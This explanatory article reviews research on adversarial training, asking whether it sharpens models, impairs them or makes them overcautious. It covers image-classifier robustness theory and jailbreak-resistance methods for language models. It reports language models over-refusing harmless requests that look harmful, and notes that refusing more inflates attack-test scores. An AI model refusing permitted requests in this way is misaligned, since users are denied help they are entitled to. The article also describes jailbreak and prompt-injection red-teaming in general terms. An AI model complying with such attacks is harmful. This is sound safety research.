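# Does adversarial training make AI models more skilled or impair them?

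## Adversarial training and the three possible outcomes

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to behave well on them. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, now use adversarial training mainly against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

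Adversarial training usually makes the attacks used in training succeed less often. Its other effects are harder to establish. The model may have gained a narrow skill, become worse in general, or started to treat ordinary situations as attacks.

Which of these is true matters to both developers and users. An agent that clicks and types in someone's browser becomes a more valuable target as it takes on more work, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), so developers have good reason to keep adding attacks to the training. But a model that refuses more, or can do less, also gives an attacker less to exploit. Its scores on attack tests improve for that reason alone, a problem that OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges. A developer who looks only at those scores will not notice that users are getting more refusals and failed tasks.

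### Where attacks enter the training

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as a stage in which developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a score rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, often with separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

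Developers mostly add attacks to training during the post-training stage. Supervised fine-tuning needs a full demonstration of the right response to each attack, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the attack and a way to score the model's response. Filters sit outside the model's weights, so a blocked request is not evidence of what training did to the model, even though it looks much like a refusal to the user. For example, Anthropic warned in September 2026 that the cybersecurity filters around its Fable 5.1 model would keep blocking some benign requests.

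The simplest source of attacks is a fixed set of prompts from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to talk a chatbot into saying harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks and used some of the workers' choices to train a second model that scores replies for harmlessness. That score then served as the reward in reinforcement learning. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers, so even a large set may reflect the habits of relatively few people.

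A fixed set of attacks also doesn't get harder as the model improves. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that such sets are small enough for models to overfit, so the models learn the particular attack patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes tactics. To address this, they use self-play, in which an attacking model and a group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. A defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing its task, because a defender that stopped working would resist every attack. As either side improves, the other faces a harder opponent.

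The remaining source is calculation, in which an algorithm with access to the model's weights works out which small change to an input would do the most damage. This version has the clearest mathematics.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

```
min over θ of  E(x,y)~D [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
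```

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input such as a photograph, and y for its correct label. D is the distribution the examples come from, and E means the average over it. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change δ to x, as long as δ is in the allowed set S. For images, S might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

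The inner step of the expression comes first and is an attack: with the model fixed, it searches S for the change to the input that maximizes the loss. The outer step then trains the model by adjusting θ to reduce the loss on the altered input. The cycle repeats against the updated model.

In practice the inner search is approximate. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves S. To check whether this was missing inputs with much higher loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five examples. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that the search gets near the worst case, though they could not rule out isolated worse points that it never reaches. A low loss across all of S guarantees that no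 allowed attack will work, but this guarantee does not cover attacks outside S.

Adversarial training has to be adapted for language models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. The inner loop shifts these numbers to make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. The outer loop changes the model's weights to reverse the effect.

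Hu and colleagues also separate two ways the training can fall short. The inner search may miss the worst change near a given prompt, or the training set may lack whole regions of ordinary language. They blame the second problem for the odd fact that a model may withstand an elaborate, optimised attack string and then comply with the same request in the past tense or in another language. A more thorough inner search would not fix this, because it would still cover only the area around prompts in the set.

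Another difference from image classifiers is that a language model trained only on harmful requests can succeed by refusing everything. An image classifier has no such shortcut because different pictures need different labels. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues penalize the model for drifting from the original model's responses on a "retain set" of ordinary conversations. How well the model keeps its other abilities depends partly on what that set contains and how heavily the penalty is weighted.

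The other sources of attacks loosely fit the same scheme. People carry out the inner step once, in advance, to produce a fixed set of prompts, whereas in self-play another model carries it out repeatedly.

### Three outcomes and four measurements

*Specialised competence* means the model gets better at handling the attacks it was trained on, and perhaps similar ones, while keeping its other abilities. *General impairment* means it gets worse at tasks unrelated to the attacks. Work on image classifiers includes a proof that robustness must reduce accuracy in some settings, and language model researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" for the general ability a model loses when it is trained to be safe. A *distorted prior* means training changes the model's default expectation, and the model applies it where it does not fit. It might, for example, treat a chemistry student's question as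 if it came from a poisoner. Psychologists similarly disagree about whether childhood adversity leaves deficits or adaptations.

Telling these outcomes apart takes four measurements. The first two are attack success rates, the share of attacks on which the model fails. One is for attacks like those in training, and the other is for held-out attacks, a kind used only for testing. A held-out result proves more when the test attacks differ more from the training attacks, since a new wording of a familiar trick is an easier test than a new trick.

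The third measurement is performance on unrelated work such as mathematics or programming. Evaluators need to read the failures as well as count them, because a refusal and a wrong answer receive the same score.

The fourth is the over-refusal rate, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts such prompts into 18 types, including violent verbs aimed at inanimate objects, harmful themes in fiction, and historical discussion. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts partial refusals separately from full ones, and includes conversations in which a model follows several instructions and then refuses a safe one.

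A model's over-refusal rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused 0.59% of sensitive but permissible requests in a broad test without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request). When it worked as a coding agent with a system prompt, it failed to help with about 8% of a set of permitted cybersecurity tasks.

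Each outcome, if it occurred alone, would leave a different pattern:

| Outcome | Attacks like those in training | Held-out attacks | Unrelated ability tests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised competence | Fewer succeed | Fewer succeed, at least among similar ones | No change | No more refusals |
| General impairment | Usually fewer succeed | Could go either way | Scores fall | Could go either way |
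| Distorted prior | Fewer succeed | Fewer succeed, even among unfamiliar ones | Little change | More refusals |

A model could do well on unfamiliar attacks just by becoming more wary of everything, so good results in the held-out column are weaker evidence of general learning than is usually assumed.

The three outcomes can also occur together. A single training run could teach a model to recognise injected instructions, lower its mathematics score by a few points and make it refuse more questions about explosives.

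### Sensitivity and criterion

Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests are most informative together, and signal detection theory can combine them. Applied here, the theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

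Both follow from two observed rates. A hit is the refusal of a harmful request and a false alarm is the refusal of a harmless one. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so d′ = 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81. Its developer tries two kinds of training, A and B, each starting from this model.

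| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| After training A | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| After training B | 95% | 45% | 1.77 | −0.76 |

Judged by harmful requests alone, A and B are equally good. But A has moved the two groups of requests further apart, while B has left them where they were and lowered the threshold. The model that came out of B has only become readier to refuse. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests it would get 75% right, down from 80% before training; after A the figure is 92.5%. (The criterion falls under A as well, because c counts from the midpoint, and the midpoint moved when the groups separated.)

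Real cases tend to fit the three outcomes less neatly. In Anthropic's test of malicious and permitted cybersecurity requests, the refusal rate on malicious ones rose from 76.60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.37% for Sonnet 5, while success on permitted ones fell from 97.33% to 91.55%. If every failure on a permitted request was a refusal, d′ rose from about 2.66 to 2.81 and c fell from 0.60 to −0.03, so most of the change was in readiness to refuse. With only 61 distinct prompts of each kind, the small rise in d′ could easily be chance, and the two models differ in many ways besides their exposure to attacks.

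Changing the system prompt can move the criterion without any training. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. The average criterion was 0.51 with vague instructions and 0.36 with explicit ones that included a fallback rule, while d′ stayed close to 2.4. Across models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 4.08, but this is not a fair ranking because d′ depends on how hard the requests are, and three models, including the top scorer, faced only 28 to 30 requests while the others faced 850. The automated judge that labelled the replies agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a small sample.

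Training can change either sensitivity or the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a different decision, whether a situation calls for action at all. Two of the models tested scored almost the same on one test, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the available tool and the other used it most of the time. The researchers then altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to act, and trained the original to imitate the altered copy. In four models, this shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

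A lower criterion does not by itself show that a model has a distorted prior. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is the share of requests that are harmful. When half are harmful, the best c is 0. When one in ten is, a model with a d′ of 1.81 should have a c of about 1.21, and a threshold suited to the even mixture will make it refuse far too much. But helping an attacker may be much worse than turning away a student, in which case a developer could want a low threshold even where attacks are rare. A low criterion may also have a cause other than an expectation of harm. When Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "No" meant acting, they found that most of the apparent reluctance to act in four of the models they examined was a preference for answering "No".

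## Whether robustness must cost accuracy: theory and image classifiers

Image classifiers trained on attacks often become worse at labelling ordinary pictures. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image within a fixed limit. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed about why standard accuracy tends to fall as robust accuracy rises. Some argued that the task itself makes the fall unavoidable under any training method, while others blamed the methods of the time or a shortage of data.

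General impairment means doing worse at tasks unrelated to the attacks. Most of these networks perform only one task, so the closest measure in most of this work is a fall in standard accuracy.

### A task with an unavoidable conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y and d + 1 features, which are simply numbers:

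```
y  = +1 or −1, with equal probability
x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise
x₂, ..., x_(d+1)  each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1
```

The first feature is strong. If p is 0.95, a classifier that reads only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The others are weak because η is small. If there are 10,000 of them and η is 0.03, each one alone has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. To get the best standard accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak features.

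Now an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, its mean under the opposite label. The average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same change can't flip the sign of the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer mixture of the features escapes this. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

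δp / (1 − p)

Here δ is an error rate, not the attacker's change as in the min-max formula. With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

The reason lies in inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. Without an attacker, these conflicts make up 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. When the attacker reverses the weak features, conflicts make up 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell these conflicts from natural ones, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which gives correct answers on at most 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, every feature points to the wrong label. A classifier could get those right only by being wrong on ordinary inputs whose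 features all agree.

The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as standard accuracy falls. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, but one with 95% standard accuracy can reach 95% robust accuracy by ignoring the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues showed that adversarial training makes a simple linear classifier do this. Its standard accuracy falls by almost five points, and its robust accuracy rises from under 1% to 95%. More data would not remove the trade-off, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of how the examples are generated.

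In this task, the model loses accuracy on ordinary inputs because it discards evidence that is true but easy to forge. Discarding that evidence is still the right response to this attacker.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

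Natural error is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that an allowed change can push across its dividing line between labels.

They also gave an example where reducing one of the two parts increases the other. Points lie along a line, and the correct label alternates between stretches as short as the attacker's reach. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move every point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point "positive" is wrong half the time, but it has no boundaries for an attacker to move points across, so its robust error is only 50%.

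Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

```
min over f of  E [ L(f(X), Y)  +  (1/λ) · max over X′ near X of  L(f(X), f(X′)) ]
```

The first term penalises the classifier when its output on an ordinary image X doesn't match the correct label Y. The second penalises the difference between its output on X and its output on the nearby image X′ where the two differ most, whether or not either output is correct. The developer sets 1/λ, and a higher value puts more weight on robustness. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has no such setting because it uses only the altered image and its label.

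Zhang and colleagues varied the setting on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At 0.1, standard accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy was 26.53%. At 1 they were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by about four, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only six and lowered standard accuracy by about five. The loss evidently depends on the task, since on the handwritten digits of MNIST, raising the setting from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

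The split is true by definition, so it doesn't prove that a conflict exists. A classifier could in principle have zero error of both kinds if examples from different classes are far enough apart.

### More data and separated classes

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offered a different explanation for poor robustness, which is that there is too little training data. In their artificial task, the two labels are overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, with the overlap chosen so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% standard error. Robustness against a change of size ε in every coordinate requires far more examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, up to a constant, every possible learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack, while simple averaging succeeds with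 about ε²√d. For scale, a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, whose square root is about 55, although the constants in these bounds are unknown.

In this task, a large enough dataset makes the classifier both accurate and robust, whereas no amount of data does so in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Experiments suggested that too little data was at least part of the problem with real images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it labelled nearly all of the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. On more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

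The need for extra data also varies with the kind of image. In a second artificial task, where each feature is either +1 or −1, rounding every feature to the nearer value undoes any small change, so one example is again enough. Adding a rounding step to the network helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, went further and argued that standard image collections do not force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, defined as the largest change in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a usual attack limit of 0.031. After setting aside a handful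 of duplicated or very noisy images, they found that the smallest distance in each of the four collections they examined was more than twice the usual limit.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. One such classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a dog picture by less than r, it is still within r of a dog and more than r from every cat, so the classifier still labels it a dog. The task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its two classes follow bell curves, which extend indefinitely and overlap.

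This shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train one. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible dog and cat, while a developer has only a sample of each. A photograph of a new dog may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to some cat in the training set than to any dog there. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on images outside the collections.

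The two positions are also more compatible than they look. Tsipras and colleagues accepted that classifiers that are both accurate and robust may exist for real benchmarks. They argued that ordinary networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile pixel patterns, and that adversarial training stops networks from relying on them. Whether the network then learns more robust patterns instead depends on the data, the size of the network and the training method.

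Yang and colleagues tested part of this by adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On the house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's standard accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19% and its robust accuracy from 51.39% to 55.22%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% standard accuracy, so most of the gap between the two had closed. On CIFAR-10, their most robust method gained almost four points of robust accuracy but only 0.2 points of standard accuracy, which remained about nine points below the ordinary network's.

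### Accuracy lost and gains elsewhere

The clearest measurements of how much accuracy adversarial training loses come from training the same network with and without attacks. Tsipras and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 at three attack strengths, where strength is the largest allowed change to a colour value on a scale of 255 steps. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of images that must be under attack before the adversarially trained network gets more images right overall.

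| Attack strength | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% | 3.6% |
| 4 steps | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% | 8.9% |
| 8 steps | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% | 23% |

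Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will see ordinary street signs nearly all the time and altered ones rarely. A designer who counts all mistakes equally would therefore choose the ordinary network at any of these strengths. That choice changes if one successful attack does much more harm than one ordinary mistake, and the same consideration applies when a developer sets a refusal threshold.

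Adversarial training sometimes raises standard accuracy. It did so when Tsipras and colleagues used only a small part of the training data, most clearly on MNIST, because the altered images served as useful extra examples. As they added data, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on one task and improve performance on others. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on 12 other classification tasks and on detecting and outlining objects. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. This is good evidence that adversarial training does not impair image networks in general,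 though it doesn't show how well they handle a new task without further training.

The features that the networks learn may explain the result. Tsipras and colleagues computed which pixels most affect a network's output. In ordinary networks these pixels looked like noise, while in robust networks they followed edges and other shapes that a person would notice.

Training on attacked images can even improve accuracy on ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of image, using a method called AdvProp. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages taken over the images in a batch. Attacked images have different averages, so AdvProp gives them a separate set of these layers. The rest of the network learns from both kinds of image. After training, the network uses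 only the batch-normalisation layers for ordinary images, as the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains.

In a large network, AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Gains were bigger on harder variants: 6.5 points on corrupted images, 7.0 on natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and 4.8 on images with altered textures. Bigger networks benefited more. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes that the method greatly increases the computation needed for training.

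Those four tests show that training on attacked inputs need not harm a network, at least when it can process attacked and ordinary inputs differently. But none of them involves an attacker who searches for the worst change, so they don't show that a network can resist such an attacker without losing accuracy.

### Robots

Accuracy on a fixed set of images may be a poor measure of how well a machine acts on what it sees. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognised hand gestures that switched this behaviour on and off, and another turned laser range-finder readings into movements.

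They trained the movement network so that it provably never drives forward when an obstacle is close, under three increasingly strict versions of the rule. With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven test courses. Under the three versions of the rule, it completed five, four and none. But an attacker could make the ordinary network choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, while the networks trained on the rule were immune to this attack.

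Under the two milder rules, the robot failed only while moving forward, on courses such as a narrow hallway or a route around boxes. These situations lie just outside those the rules cover. The network seems to have applied a lesson about obstacles to places where the way is clear, which resembles a distorted prior. Under the strictest rule, the network's accuracy on ordinary test readings fell from 84.7% to 53.2%, which looks more like a broad loss of ability.

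The gesture network's performance declined less at first. Training on changes of one colour step lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 98.4% to 92.8%, but it made two errors in the physical tests with or without this training. At two steps, accuracy fell to 71.9% and the errors rose to 18. The test was small, with one robot in seven scenarios, but the decline at the higher settings was steep.

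*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem. The researchers trained 456 models, including larger networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In a driving simulator, most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. None of the networks trained against the stronger attacks could drive safely, and adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn conditions, which were not in the training data.

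They concluded that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but some of their own numbers don't support this. In the gesture task, training one network on changes of two steps lowered its accuracy on new images from 93.5% to 76.0%, but raised robust accuracy from 2.3% to 55.3%. The claim is easier to defend where they compare the accuracy lost with the few points that the newer techniques recovered, although in the laser task the loss was only several times larger.

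The best result in the gesture task came from the largest vision transformer, with training that combined strong attacks and deliberate disturbances to its weights. It scored 88.9% on new images and 89.7% on attacked images from the original collection, compared with 85.9% and 20.8% for the same network with ordinary training. The combined training did not visibly reduce this network's accuracy, although a smaller transformer with ordinary training scored higher on the new images, at 94.1%.

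### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

These studies are several years old, and the gap has since narrowed but not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows the average loss of standard accuracy for robust models whose exact architecture also has a published result from ordinary training. It also shows the scores of the most robust model on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

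| Benchmark and attack limit | Average loss, same architecture | Most robust model: standard accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per colour value | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 4.0 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per colour value | 14.0 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per colour value | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |

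In 2018, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported, with standard accuracy of 87%. The best model in the table exceeds both figures, but its standard accuracy is still about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, while the accuracy of the best ordinary model rose from 87.54% to 91.0%.

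Bunzel took the ordinary scores from published papers and model collections instead of retraining each network. The data and training recipes therefore differ within each pair, so the gaps are not purely an effect of adversarial training. The comparison also includes no robust models newer than 2024, so it could miss later progress.

Small networks also seem to trade some accuracy for robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports about 83% standard and 51% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a new method designed to ease this trade-off. With a leading earlier method, training against a stronger attacker lowered final standard accuracy from 82.05% to 78.82% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.39 points.

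More data has helped less than the result of Schmidt and colleagues might suggest. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images. This is only an indirect test, because the models also differed in how they were trained.

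### What does not carry over to language models

In all of this work, the attacker's changes don't alter the right answer, since a picture of a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a dog. But a jailbreak can rewrite a request completely, put it inside a story or spread it over several messages, so the attacks don't all lie within a small region around the original request. Even for images, Yang and colleagues warn that small pixel changes cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. The accuracy losses above therefore can't be used to estimate what a language model would lose.

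In Zhang and colleagues' example, the classifier that always answers "positive" is robust but wrong on half of ordinary inputs. A language model that always refuses loses no points on a test made up of harmful requests, so its failures show up only when it is tested on harmless ones.

The argument that relies on separated classes also fails for some requests. A student and a poisoner can type exactly the same question about a toxin, so the distance between their requests is zero, although the ideal responses may differ. No training method can teach a model to tell them apart from the text alone, so a developer has to decide how the model should treat both.

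The idea behind the Tsipras theorem may apply to language models better than its numbers do. These models also receive evidence that is informative in ordinary use but easy to forge, such as a user's claim to be a nurse. If attackers in the training data often make false claims of this kind, a model could learn to ignore all such claims, and real nurses would get worse answers. The theorem covers only one artificial task, so it doesn't prove that this happens, but it describes how a model could lose useful ability by correctly learning not to trust evidence that attackers can forge.

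## Language models trained to resist jailbreaks

Researchers measure the effects of jailbreak training on a language model by training a finished model further on attacks and comparing it with the original. The trained model usually resists many more attacks and scores nearly as well on tests of knowledge, but it more often refuses harmless requests that look harmful. It also tends to stay vulnerable to kinds of attack that the training left out.

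Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models with 14 billion weights or fewer, because the methods require access to a model's internals. The most studied model, Llama3-8B, dates from 2024. Larger and newer models may respond differently.

### The training methods

The first method that worked against a range of attacks searched for attacks made of real words, which took thousands of passes through the model for each one. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with *continuous adversarial training*, which shifts the embeddings of a harmful prompt in ten small steps. This needed at least 299 times less computation. For each harmful prompt x, the training lowers the sum of three terms:

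```
− log P(refusal | x + δ)  +  log P(harmful reply | x + δ)  +  λ · (loss on ordinary conversations)
```

P is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and δ is a shift chosen to make the harmful reply more likely. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The third, weighted by λ, keeps the model useful.

Training on shifted embeddings made all five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained more robust, on average, to attacks made of words. This wasn't obvious in advance, because no user can type a shifted embedding. When they fine-tuned one model in the same way but without the attacks, its robustness did not improve, so the gain seems to come from the attacks and not just from more practice at refusing.

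*Latent adversarial training* attacks a language model further inside, at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, shifted the activations at four layers towards a harmful reply and trained the model to refuse anyway. They chose activations because these represent text more abstractly than the input does. Combined with embedding attacks, the method cut the success rate of optimised-suffix attacks on Llama3-8B from about 20% to 1%. Finding the shifts takes about two-thirds of the computation in a typical set-up, according to He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*.

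*Circuit breakers* do without a search for attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, ran harmful text through a model and trained it until its activations no longer resembled the original model's. The training lowers two quantities:

```
on harmful text:        max(0, cosine similarity between original and new activations)
on ordinary examples:   distance between original and new activations
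```

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Once the similarity between the model's old and new activations reaches 0, the model can no longer use the old ones to continue a harmful reply, whatever prompt led to it. Researchers often compare circuit breakers with adversarial training, though the method is not strictly adversarial training. On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% over ten test conditions, while a conversation-quality score fell only from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) soon re-evaluated the method and reported that the original tests may have overestimated its resistance to embedding attacks.

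*MixAT* (2025) trains models on both word attacks and embedding shifts, on the premise that word attacks are too slow to find in large numbers and that training on embedding shifts alone generalises less well.

### The retain set

The ordinary conversations in the third term of the loss are the *retain set*, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. Most of the studies here take it from UltraChat, a large set of conversations on general topics. Training either teaches the model to reproduce the answers in those conversations or penalizes it when its predicted words differ from the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better.

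A retain set protects only behaviour similar to what it contains. The word-attack method that Xhonneux and colleagues set out to improve also used UltraChat, but the resulting model refused "Tell me a story" while answering "Could you please tell me a story?" Most of the harmful prompts in its training were commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. It also complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased politely, which suggests it was responding to the grammar more than to the harm.

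Standard tests of ability did not detect this fault. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that evaluators usually run these tests without the chat template, the fixed formatting that a chat product puts around a user's message. A model can therefore refuse most requests when the template is present and still score well on the tests.

### What XSTest measures

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of refusal with 250 safe prompts in ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, and sensitive historical events. The researchers also made 200 harmful counterparts through small edits to the safe prompts. They read every reply and labelled it full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a reply that first declines and then answers.

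With its developer's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts too strongly to certain words and too little to the rest of the sentence.

Every safe prompt in XSTest is a single sentence written to resemble a harmful one, so a model's refusal rate on these prompts overstates how often it refuses ordinary users' requests.

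### The same models before and after training

Hu and colleagues made the most informative comparison, using versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They tested the methods above and their own, *distributional adversarial training*, which applies continuous adversarial training to a wider range of prompts. A second language model generates 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, and the researchers keep the 16 most effective. They also trained a version of Llama3-8B on these prompts without the embedding shifts.

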